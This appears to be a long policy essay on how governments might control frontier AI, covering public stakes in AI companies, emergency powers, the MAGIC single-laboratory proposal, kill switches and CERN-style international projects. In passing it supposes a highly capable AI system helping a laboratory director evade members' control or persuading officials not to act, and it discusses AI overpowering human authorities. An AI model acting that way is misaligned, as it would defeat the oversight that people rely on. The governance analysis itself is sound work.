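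On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. At the $852 billion valuation investors set in March, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). A new public wealth vehicle would hold the shares, and the government would pay nothing. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give up similar stakes. The talks were very preliminary, and no deal had followed by late November. Stan (2026) had pointed out in June, in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, that no legal mechanism existed for such a plan.

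Five per cent of the shares would give the government few votes, so the larger danger is a conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observes that officials would be deciding whether to limit OpenAI's models while the government had a financial stake in the company. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), suspect that companies might agree because executives expect the favourable policy they get in return to be worth more than the stock they give up. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax the energy that AI companies use and have governments build their own AI.

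Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that a separate fund hold any public stake in an AI company, rather than a ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and it would have no special power over what a model produces. The companies would get no protection from competition law, liability or safety rules. This design would keep a president from running a company through its shares, but it would also rule out the veto that Bernie Sanders wants as a protection against harmful decisions by the companies.

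A government can gain more control with fewer shares if those shares carry veto rights. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the administration obtained a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions. A golden share in an AI company could let the government block the sale of the company's model weights or the removal of its safety rules, at no cost to the taxpayer. Officials could also use it to force the company to accept a contract permitting "any lawful use" of its models.

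The government can also influence a company without owning shares in it. Nvidia makes most of the chips that train frontier models. In November its board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over alleged misconduct, and reinstated him less than two weeks later, reportedly after heavy lobbying by the White House. Trump said afterwards that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, though he worried about legal problems such as insider trading. He personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia stock. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest.

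### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

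If the auditors are good and can publish what they find, outsiders could learn more about the companies under the accord than they know now. But a company that dismissed its auditor would be breaking a promise without breaking any law. The accord gives the government no authority over any model, so it is not a step towards a national project.

On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office and is a former partner in the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

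Trump had signed an order five days earlier telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, so the force's name does not indicate how capable the AI is. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force is not a research laboratory. Its members have 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's proper role. They will also look at how companies report breaches and hacks, and at what agencies could do about them under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

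The report could still lead to something larger, so the choice of members matters. Aschenbrenner wanted the Senate to confirm the people in charge of an AGI project. The Senate did confirm Clayton, but as head of the intelligence agencies, before anyone had made him responsible for AI. Michael is a member of the force while his department is fighting Anthropic in court. Clayton has already said that "the risk of not being first is high", the same reason the Commission gave for a Manhattan Project.

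### What a president could take by law

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, whose best-known power is the priority order. A supplier may refuse such an order if it does not sell the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were part of its regular terms, and that it did not sell a version of Claude trained without them. The Pentagon could have answered that the terms were negotiable, since Anthropic had already changed them for national security customers. Neither side had to make these arguments in court, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

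Officials can also use the Act to collect information. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used it to issue an order requiring developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers every few years, which gives lawmakers a regular chance to narrow them.

The Act no longer lets a president seize a company's property. The 1950 version let him requisition goods and plants needed for national defence, as long as the government paid for them, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

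On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' own managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. Truman's lawyers said the procedures in the Defense Production Act were too slow, and relied instead on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief.

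The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to take private property, and that Truman had it from neither. In a separate opinion that has become more influential, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Congress had considered a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947 and rejected it, which put Truman in the weakest position. He gave the mills back, and the steelworkers went on strike.

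A president who sent soldiers to take OpenAI's data centres on his own authority would therefore probably lose in court. The ruling offers much less protection when a president can point to a statute, even an old or vague one. The two judges who upheld Hegseth's designation had to decide only whether a procurement law could cover Anthropic's refusal, not whether a president has a general power over AI companies, and they resolved the doubts in the government's favour. Lutnick's department used export law in the same way. Officials who want control can look for statutes like these instead of attempting seizure.

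Congress could authorise the purchase of AI companies, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. At 2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost more than $2.8 trillion, and a controlling share about half as much. The government would still owe compensation if it copied the model weights and left the company with the originals, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property and that their value lies in keeping others out. The government also could not force the researchers to stay, so a project to build better models would need their consent.

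### Who wants nationalisation, and who fears it

As the Pentagon was turning against Anthropic, Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism reported the remark along with the view of the journalist Casey Newton that Altman did not want the government to take over the companies, at least not yet. Altman's later proposal of a 5 per cent stake fits Newton's reading, since it would give the public some of the profits without changing who controls the companies. His remark is still worth taking seriously as a view about who should hold AGI, because he runs one of the companies that might build it, but he has not said who would restrain the government.

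Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned other executives that they were bringing nationalisation on themselves. In March he argued that the public would not let companies take away office workers' jobs and also refuse to help the military. In June he said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", and that he had been telling the heads of large technology companies so for six months. His advice was tactical, and it suits Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon and gains when other companies cooperate with the military. But if companies avoid nationalisation by accepting every military contract on the government's terms, the government gets much of what ownership would give it.

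Sacks attacked Sanders's bill on 5 June, hours before Trump spoke warmly of public stakes. He wrote that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that a government with its own central AI could rewrite history, watch Americans on a huge scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He argued that America would not have won the race if it beat China and then adopted a Chinese-style social credit system. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks also blamed AI executives for frightening the public with predictions of job losses.

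This is a strong argument against concentrating power, and it applies to a Republican project as much as to Sanders's fund. But Sacks puts too much weight on ownership. The government owned no shares in Anthropic when Hegseth demanded the use of Claude for any lawful purpose, possibly including surveillance that Anthropic wanted to rule out.

Ackerman has a similar fear but reaches the opposite conclusion. He called for public ownership in October, and readers took his column for a call to bail the companies out. In his reply of 2 November, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) says that the owners should get nothing, unlike the shareholders whom the French government paid when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. He also criticises a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators could block a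 model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause a billion dollars of damage. He calls nationalisation a question of sovereignty, which "the people must win".

Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to bring AI companies into public ownership, but without its requisition power the Act cannot transfer a company, and the Fifth Amendment rules out confiscation without payment. His plan would need a different law and probably a different reading of the Constitution. He argues that public ownership would itself be the check on power, since voters would control what shareholders control now. That check depends heavily on who is in office. In 2026, the administration that wanted Claude without limits on surveillance would have controlled a nationalised Anthropic, which could not have refused its demand.

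In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a more conditional argument, that the government should take over the two companies if investors lost faith in them. They argued that a takeover after a crash would be legal and comparatively cheap, and would keep the models from going to whoever bought what was left of the companies. A loss of faith looked unlikely in November, when Anthropic was worth almost two trillion dollars.

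### Which steps were soft nationalisation

This section counts a step as a move towards government control if it let officials decide something about a company's models that the company would otherwise have decided. Kalash uses a broader definition. He argues that nationalisation "has already begun", and he counts subsidies, the allocation of computing power and government purchasing as parts of it. That definition is less useful here because it makes almost any industry that deals with the state partly nationalised.

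| Step | What the government gained | Soft nationalisation? | Who could restrain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | A science platform, with company money | No | Congress, through the Energy Department's budget |
| "Any lawful use" demand and designation | Power to keep Claude out of military work | An attempt, which Anthropic resisted | Courts; Congress, by amending the 2018 law |
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | Nothing, since Hegseth only threatened it | It would have been | Courts; Congress, at each renewal |
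| Export controls of June 2026 | A veto over who could use two models | Yes, for 18 days | Congress; courts only weakly |
| Review before release | Early access and unpublished changes | Partly, because refusal looks risky | Companies, if they refuse; Congress |
| Stake in OpenAI | Nothing yet | Only with votes or a veto | Congress; OpenAI's board and investors |
| White House accord | Promises | No | Companies and their auditors |
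| Super Intelligence Force | A coordinating group and a report | No | Congress, through hearings and money |

Congress appears in almost every row, but it did little in 2026. It passed no statute on when officials may stop a model's release, so the Commerce Department could make up its procedure as it went along. It also let the administration build its portfolio of shares without a vote. The companies were a more active check than Congress, but an unreliable one, because they had commercial reasons for resisting or giving way.

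The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. Some of them had already asked for documents about the government's stakes in mining companies, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute expects them to investigate all of the government's stakes. They will be able to summon officials, demand records and delay funding. Narrowing the export and procurement laws would be much harder, since Trump could veto any bill that limited his powers, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

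## The Multinational AGI Consortium: one permitted developer for the world

Even if the American government took control of every AI company in the United States, developers in China and elsewhere could carry on. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (October 2023) proposed a treaty that would create a single laboratory and make it the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They wanted to prevent AI from escaping human control and causing a global catastrophe. They described the ban and the laboratory's security in some detail, but wrote very little about who would govern the laboratory.

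### From the Island to the consortium

The idea had appeared in the press six months earlier. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, described a thought experiment called the Island in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. "God-like AI" was his name for a superintelligence that learns and acts on its own. On the Island, researchers trying to build it would work in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and nobody could sell the results until they were provably safe. He compared this with research that makes viruses more dangerous, which governments have sometimes halted. Narrow AI tools could follow looser rules, like those for new drugs.

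Hogarth was angry that a few private companies were making decisions for everyone without democratic oversight. He did not say who would oversee the Island, though he pointed to CERN as a precedent. Later that year the British government made him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which tested companies' models rather than replacing the companies.

Andrea Miotti, then head of governance and strategy at the AI company Conjecture, turned the Island into a proposal for an institution. His September 2023 Time article, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, called for an international body that would take AGI out of private hands and share its discoveries only once they were demonstrably safe. He also used CERN as a model, but CERN has never had a monopoly, and no treaty forbids other countries from building particle accelerators.

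His two co-authors, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis, had earlier taken a more cautious position. Their *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) called for a United Nations advisory body to hold consultations on how much risk the world should accept and to advocate a halt to dangerous research. The October paper proposed a prohibition instead.

### Stopping a model before it exists

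Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing an AI model after training, as some regulatory plans propose, is too late because a system might become dangerous during training. Governments control biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer one. In the same way, overseers would have to watch a model throughout its development and abort the training if they saw signs of dangerous capabilities. Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that this requires one central facility and a ban on all other advanced development.

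The paper's argument supports early checks better than it supports a monopoly, since a regulator could also watch several companies' training runs and stop any of them. The better reason for a monopoly is the race between companies. Safer methods may produce weaker or less profitable systems, a drawback the paper calls a "safety tax". A national regulator could require every company within its borders to use safer methods anyway, but could not require this of foreign companies.

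### How the ban would work

Member governments would enforce the ban by ordering cloud companies to prevent any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about the amount that Hogarth gave for the largest model of 2022. Cloud companies already track the size of training runs, so the authors expect no new domestic monitoring, but governments would have to verify one another's enforcement. To make the ban last, members would keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out of the consortium or broke its rules.

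This looked manageable in 2023. The paper quotes an estimate by compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

The proposed limit is now very low. An Nvidia H100, the paper's example chip, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster of 100,000 could reach the limit in about three hours at full speed. Adopting it today would outlaw training models like those companies already sell to millions of people. A higher limit could allow those models and reserve the next generation for the consortium, but like any fixed cap on compute, it would weaken as algorithms improved. The paper therefore proposes lowering the limit over time. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban, so the monopoly would have to become more intrusive to remain effective.

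Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether governments could agree on the ban or which laws would enforce it. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries might start with national bans and build a treaty on them. Miotti drafted some of the missing legal text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

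### Inside the laboratory

The laboratory would aim to build advanced AI as safely as possible, even if that took much longer. Researchers would begin with models about as capable as the best available, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and look for designs whose behaviour they could understand and limit. Once they had proved such a model safe, they would slowly move on to more capable ones. If they could not prove it, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

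The paper does not explain how the laboratory would get its first models from the companies that own them. In *Taking control*, which is dated 2025 but addresses Britain's November 2023 AI safety summit, Miotti (2025) concedes that experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this sense. The laboratory might therefore spend years on its first step, which would disappoint anyone hoping for rapid benefits but would be consistent with the plan.

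Security would be extremely strict, with biometric locks, patrols, and no internet connection for sensitive systems. Scientists would work in separate compartments and accept monitoring of their private lives. They would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

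The proposal calls for secrecy because the laboratory might find ways to get the same ability from a smaller model, and anyone who applied those methods to the largest existing models could make them far more powerful. The laboratory would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. The proposal acknowledges that one secretive laboratory may make slower progress on safety than many independent groups. As an alternative, it considers a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. These would be harder to secure, but members would have several groups of experts who could examine one another's work.

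### Members, benefits and votes

The United States and China might lead the consortium at first, with a group of supporting countries, but they would need to promise early that every other country could join. Many member countries would take part in the ban, but few would take part in the most advanced research. The laboratory would choose scientists for their expertise, screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and balance its staff internationally as far as possible.

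States whose scientists were not admitted would still share the benefits. The authors expect the first benefits to be scientific discoveries from narrow AI systems, such as new medicines. Passing a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. If the laboratory later built safe general-purpose systems, they could automate a large part of paid work, and members would have to divide the profits. That would be harder, because a larger share for one country would leave less for the others. The authors call for an equitable division but offer no formula.

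The proposal has no voting rule either. It includes no board, no way to appoint or dismiss a director and no procedure for a member that wants to leave. It is unclear, then, whether the United States and Singapore would have equal votes, or who would decide that a system was safe enough to release. Hogarth's complaint that a few unaccountable people make consequential decisions could apply to the consortium too.

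### The kill switch and *A Narrow Path*

Miotti adds an emergency system in *Taking control*. Officials would monitor advanced AI for danger, raise an alarm if the risk passed an agreed level, and order the developer or its cloud provider to stop training or withdraw the model. They would practise regularly, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

He also divides AI development into three tiers. Small projects would be unregulated. Above a "danger threshold", companies would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk was acceptably low. Above a higher "moratorium threshold", only MAGIC could develop AI. Member states would meet at least once a year to discuss that threshold, but MAGIC itself would set and update it. MAGIC would therefore decide what everyone else may develop, and its leaders could lower the threshold to protect their own position while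 calling it a safety measure.

Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the 2023 summit, but no such treaty exists. In 2024 he and several co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, which proposes a different sequence of steps. Countries would first pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions, including a joint laboratory, a safety commission and a tribunal, that are stable enough to survive rivalry between states. They would work on the science needed for very powerful AI under human control only once those institutions were in place.

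The checks are stronger than in the 2023 paper, since separate bodies are better placed to refuse the laboratory's requests. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed in 2024 by the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, has a similar separation. A council would take political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes. The riskiest permitted AI would exist only in a joint laboratory.

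Separate bodies could still fail together if the same few governments chose all their members. The 20-year delay may be a better protection, because a laboratory without superintelligence is much less useful for seizing power.

### What Miotti campaigns for now

Miotti now runs ControlAI, a campaign group whose main demand is a ban on superintelligence. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit it. Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) says the group had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians by January 2026, and counts over 110 British lawmakers in its coalition.

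The group has also drafted a bill, which it published on 7 September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to introduce it the next day, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the bill would ban AI capable of seriously damaging national security by overpowering or getting round human authorities. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have a duty to seek a global ban. Bills of this kind seldom become law without government support.

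In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed a national version of the kill switch, tabling an amendment that would let the British government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, says ControlAI helped draft the amendment.

These campaigns have given much less prominence to the joint laboratory than to the prohibition. A practical reason is that a parliament can ban something at home without agreeing with China on who should run a laboratory. A ban alone also concentrates power differently. It gives governments power to inspect and punish, which they could abuse, but it does not give any of them an AI system that nobody else has.

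### If the leaders or the host took control

The danger would be greatest if the laboratory built a system far ahead of any other. If its director then refused to admit inspectors, members could stop paying, chipmaking countries could stop supplying hardware, and the host could cut the electricity or send in the police. Any of these might work while the laboratory still depended on outsiders, but a very capable system might help the director find other supplies or persuade officials not to act.

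Miotti's kill switch would do little against a disloyal director. It works by telling a company or its cloud provider to stop, and the director would ignore the message. The laboratory's isolation from the internet, which helps to prevent theft and contain the AI, would also keep members from seeing or stopping anything remotely. Staff might not warn members either, because each scientist would know only part of the work and could go to prison for revealing it. Members could not turn to a rival developer for help, since they would have banned all rivals.

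One advantage of a small host is that other countries could overrule it. If Singapore's government seized the laboratory, the United States and China together could probably force it to back down, whereas nobody could easily take the laboratory back from the United States or China if either were the host. But the two powers would have to act together and quickly, and either might prefer to make a private deal. A small country also could not defend the laboratory against a great power that wanted it.

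If the United States and China jointly controlled the laboratory, they could also use it to dominate the other members, which would have given up their own advanced AI when they signed. MacAskill, of Forethought, thinks most of the gains from an international project come from two conditions, a monopoly on AGI and limits that keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The 2023 paper covers the monopoly in detail but has almost nothing on the limits.

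*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, which builds on earlier plans for centralised control, proposes to fix this by giving every participating country, as well as the central organisation, its own means to monitor and halt dangerous AI anywhere. No director or host could then safely keep control of the technology in defiance of the others. But each additional country with this veto would make the laboratory harder to run as well as harder to abuse, because any one government could halt legitimate work or threaten to do so in return for favours.

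### What a state outside could do

A country that refused to join could train a model in secret, perhaps with smuggled chips or with algorithms that needed fewer of them. It could also steal the consortium's weights or research, or recruit scientists willing to break their promises not to do similar work. If it thought the members were close to superintelligence, it could sabotage the laboratory, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to do to a national project.

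The members would respond to a country outside the consortium mainly by denying it hardware and trade. Miotti would use export controls and sanctions, and If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would also deny outsiders AI chips and the capacity to make them. This could work well against a country that imports all its chips, but it would work much less well against China, which makes its own. The plan would probably fail if either China or the United States stayed out. Each would want the other to stop first, a problem the Baruch Plan never solved.

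A member could also cheat, and would have the advantage of knowing how the inspectors worked. The consortium's discoveries might help the cheater, which is one more reason for the proposed secrecy. But the more the consortium withheld from its members, the less reason honest ones would have to stay.

### Why a ban might need a laboratory

The best argument for the consortium is that a ban alone would require every country to give up the benefits of advanced AI for little in return except safety. Medicines that such AI could help to discover would arrive later or not at all. The incentive to cheat would also be strong, because everyone else would have stopped and a successful cheat might gain a lead that nobody could close. A shared laboratory weakens that incentive because honest members expect to receive the benefits anyway, and a cheat would have to overtake a well-funded project.

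A shared laboratory might also make war less likely. According to *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, nobody may recognise the moment when AI becomes militarily decisive until it has passed, which gives rivals one more reason to strike early. A shared programme that every side can inspect would give them less to fear. This depends on members having real access to the laboratory, which is the vaguest part of the 2023 design.

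The opposite view is that the laboratory itself would be too dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work, would halt development, possibly for decades, and restrict research as well. The proposal accepts that the world would forgo useful AI and that enforcement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though it considers that risk smaller than in the present race. It argues that a halt is still justified because today's training methods do not produce AI that anyone could trust with the ability to overpower humanity. Limiting development to a single laboratory would not fix those methods.

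The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes a way to keep some benefits without a halt or a monopoly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would continue under a verified slowdown that delayed superintelligence until 2040. These competitors could still check one another, but inspectors would have to monitor many more laboratories than under MAGIC.

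The case for MAGIC is therefore strongest if researchers can learn to control advanced systems only by building them. If they can learn enough from weaker systems, governments could fund joint safety research and share its results without creating a system that a director or host might seize. Hausenloy and colleagues would have their laboratory begin with models no stronger than those already available, so its first years would resemble that safer alternative. They do not say who would make the most important decision, which is whether to build stronger models.

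## A CERN for AI

People who want governments to build AI together often point to CERN, whose members have shared the cost of very expensive machines since 1954. But plans called "CERN for AI" disagree on basic points. Some call for a project that would compete with American companies, others for one that would absorb them, and others for one that would build no frontier models. Most would let rivals continue, so they would not need the worldwide ban that the Multinational AGI Consortium would require.

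### How CERN governs itself

CERN had 23 member states by 2024, which fund it with public money. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, one for its government and one for its scientists. But each state has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions, according to Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs. A few decisions require more than a simple majority. Admitting a new member, for example, requires a unanimous vote.

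The other main rules come from the convention that European governments signed in 1953. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income but have equal votes, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has the same vote as Slovakia. The laboratory must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, and it must have "no concern with work for military requirements".

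Chatham House thinks equal votes keep any one state from abusing its position, and the mixed membership makes it harder for companies to capture the organisation. The rules do not keep politics out entirely, as CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

### Which rules would survive

CERN's equal voting works partly because no country can keep a discovery like the Higgs boson to itself. Germany, the largest contributor, can accept the same vote as every other member because it would gain little from controlling the council. Deciding how a frontier model is used would be worth a great deal, so the largest contributors to an AI project would want more votes.

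Basing contributions on national income would be the easiest of CERN's rules to keep, though the most detailed European plan would cost about €10 billion a year, roughly seven times CERN's budget.

Open publication would be the hardest of CERN's rules to keep. Physicists lose nothing by publishing their papers, but anyone who has a model's published weights can remove its safeguards and keep using it indefinitely. The ban on military work would be difficult even to define, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

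At CERN, thousands of physicists can analyse the same particle collisions. Training a frontier model ties up most of a data centre's chips for weeks or months, so members of an AI project would have to agree on which model to train. They would also have to decide what it should refuse to do and who could use it. CERN's council chooses which machines to build, but it has never had to settle questions like the last two.

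### Four projects with one name

The plan closest to the original CERN is a public laboratory where researchers from many countries share computing power. It would concentrate little power, because its strongest models would probably trail those of private companies. The International Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, criticized earlier proposals for focusing narrowly on using AI in science and academia.

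A safety research centre would study models built by others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017 and has argued for one devoted to safety. Chatham House says such a centre could produce tests of model behaviour, auditing tools and data for detecting bias, which companies may neglect because they earn little from such work. The centre would need access to the leading companies' models and training data. Companies have promised access to some researchers, but these commitments are voluntary.

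European politicians who call for a "CERN for AI" usually mean a laboratory that would build advanced models and reduce Europe's dependence on American companies. It would hold valuable model weights, but so would its competitors.

The most ambitious version is a single AGI project that replaces the existing ones. A plan from the Future of Life Institute (2024) would centralise the training of frontier models in one facility. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, calls in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for merging frontier efforts into one secure and transparent project, and thinks the idea deserves more serious study. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a milder hope. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause in building bigger models if every company joined, and that he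 had always dreamed of the laboratories collaborating scientifically as AGI drew near.

Calling these plans "a CERN for AI" makes them sound better tested than they are. Darryl Wright, in a 2023 project for a course on AI governance, warned that the comparison could lead people to wrongly believe they know how to build such an organisation. CERN's record is fair evidence that European states can pay for a laboratory together for decades, but much weaker evidence that they could control a model that one of them wanted for itself.

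### What a European laboratory would cost

In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated what Europe would need to match the leading companies' computing power by 2026. They proposed buying 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, and putting them on no more than five campuses. Chips have to exchange data at high speed during training, so scattering them across every member country would waste much of their computing power.

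The total came to €31.5 billion over three years:

- €13 billion for the superchips and €5 billion for connecting them
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each
- €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other running costs

Microsoft alone was then spending about $19 billion a quarter on data centres, so the laboratory's three-year budget equalled less than six months of that spending. Juijn and colleagues wanted the laboratory to place several bets on neglected kinds of research, such as systems with mathematical proofs that their behaviour will stay within limits, because they did not expect Europe to win by copying American methods. They still thought whichever bet succeeded would need a great deal of computing power. If so, a laboratory that started in 2027 with the same budget would be further behind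 than they planned, because the companies have kept building.

### Who would sit on its board

That first report left governance for later. Its sequel, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), came out in early 2025 and set out a design for the institution. Its mission would be to advance the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up useful applications. It would reserve at least a quarter of its computing and staff budget for basic research, such as working out what happens inside a model, so that work on quick products did not crowd it out.

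The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and have access only to lower-security research and to products that the laboratory ran for them.

Petropoulos and colleagues give control to a Member Representative Board with one political representative from each country. They consider it more honest to put politicians in charge openly than to appoint a neutral-looking board that governments would influence privately. Each representative would need approval by a supermajority. This might keep out a government's most disruptive nominee, but it would also let a majority of members exclude one who asked awkward questions.

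Unlike CERN's council, the board might weight votes partly by each country's investment. The Intelsat proposal takes this idea much further. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint and could replace the executive director, and it would approve significant decisions to train larger models or release them.

The CERN for AI would have two advisory boards of experts. A Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's most strategic work and publish part of its findings without interference from managers. Its members would propose their successors, subject to the politicians' approval. A Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on training and release and check whether the laboratory followed its safety framework. Unlike the board in Hastings-Woodhouse's American design, neither could stop a training run on its own.

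The experts' main power would therefore be to inform people. Centre for Future Generations researchers strengthen it by adopting proposals from Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who criticise secrecy and loose planning in American projects. Whistleblowers would be protected, and the laboratory would disclose what its models could do, including models still in training. The experts would also draw up a plan that tied new checks to agreed triggers. For instance, if a model passed a certain level of capability, extra approval would be required without a new debate. This is useful because leaders under pressure rarely want to add checks on themselves.

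### Who would control the models

At first the laboratory would publish its models openly. Once open release became too dangerous, it would license the weights to vetted companies, which would pay for research in return. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and sell access through its own service. This is sensible protection against terrorists and thieves, but it would concentrate control as models became more powerful. Limits on the laboratory's own leaders would therefore matter most at the last stage, when only the laboratory held the weights of its strongest models.

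The executive director would run daily operations and hire and fire the other directors. The Member Representative Board could dismiss the executive director and would get quarterly reports. Petropoulos and colleagues write that the board would operate "without formal external oversight", though it would have a duty to serve the citizens of all member countries.

Their preferred legal form would provide more oversight than that phrase suggests. They would set the laboratory up as a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body under EU law, like EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers. The European Court of Auditors examines such bodies every year, and the EU's courts could hear claims that the laboratory had broken the law. A Joint Undertaking can also be set up quickly, since EuroHPC was working ten months after it was proposed. But the EU's governments could change the founding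 rules without the votes of Britain, Switzerland or Canada.

Sharing control among several governments would make some abuses much harder. A prime minister who wanted to use the strongest model to spy on the opposition would need other countries' cooperation, whereas an American president in charge of a national project would not. Shared control would offer less protection if most of the governments wanted the same thing. If they agreed to have the model search everyone's private messages for signs of crime, the representatives who ought to object would be the ones who had asked for it, so any resistance would have to come from judges, journalists or national parliaments.

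A host country could also try to take the weights. The other members could suspend its votes, cut off its access and finally expel it, but these penalties would not get the weights back. Juijn and colleagues would start with security that protects sensitive work against criminal gangs, disloyal staff and most ordinary operations by capable foreign intelligence services. They accept that a top-priority operation by a leading power would call for stronger security, which they would add as the models became more valuable.

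### What the European Union has set up

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in 2024 to propose a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN", as quoted by Juijn and colleagues. A group of separate programmes followed.

| Programme | What it offers | Money | Who would control the models |
|---|---|---|---|
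| AI gigafactories | Up to seven large data centres | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Mainly the customers who train them |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Supercomputer time for one consortium | Up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | The EUROPA consortium, which must release its model openly |
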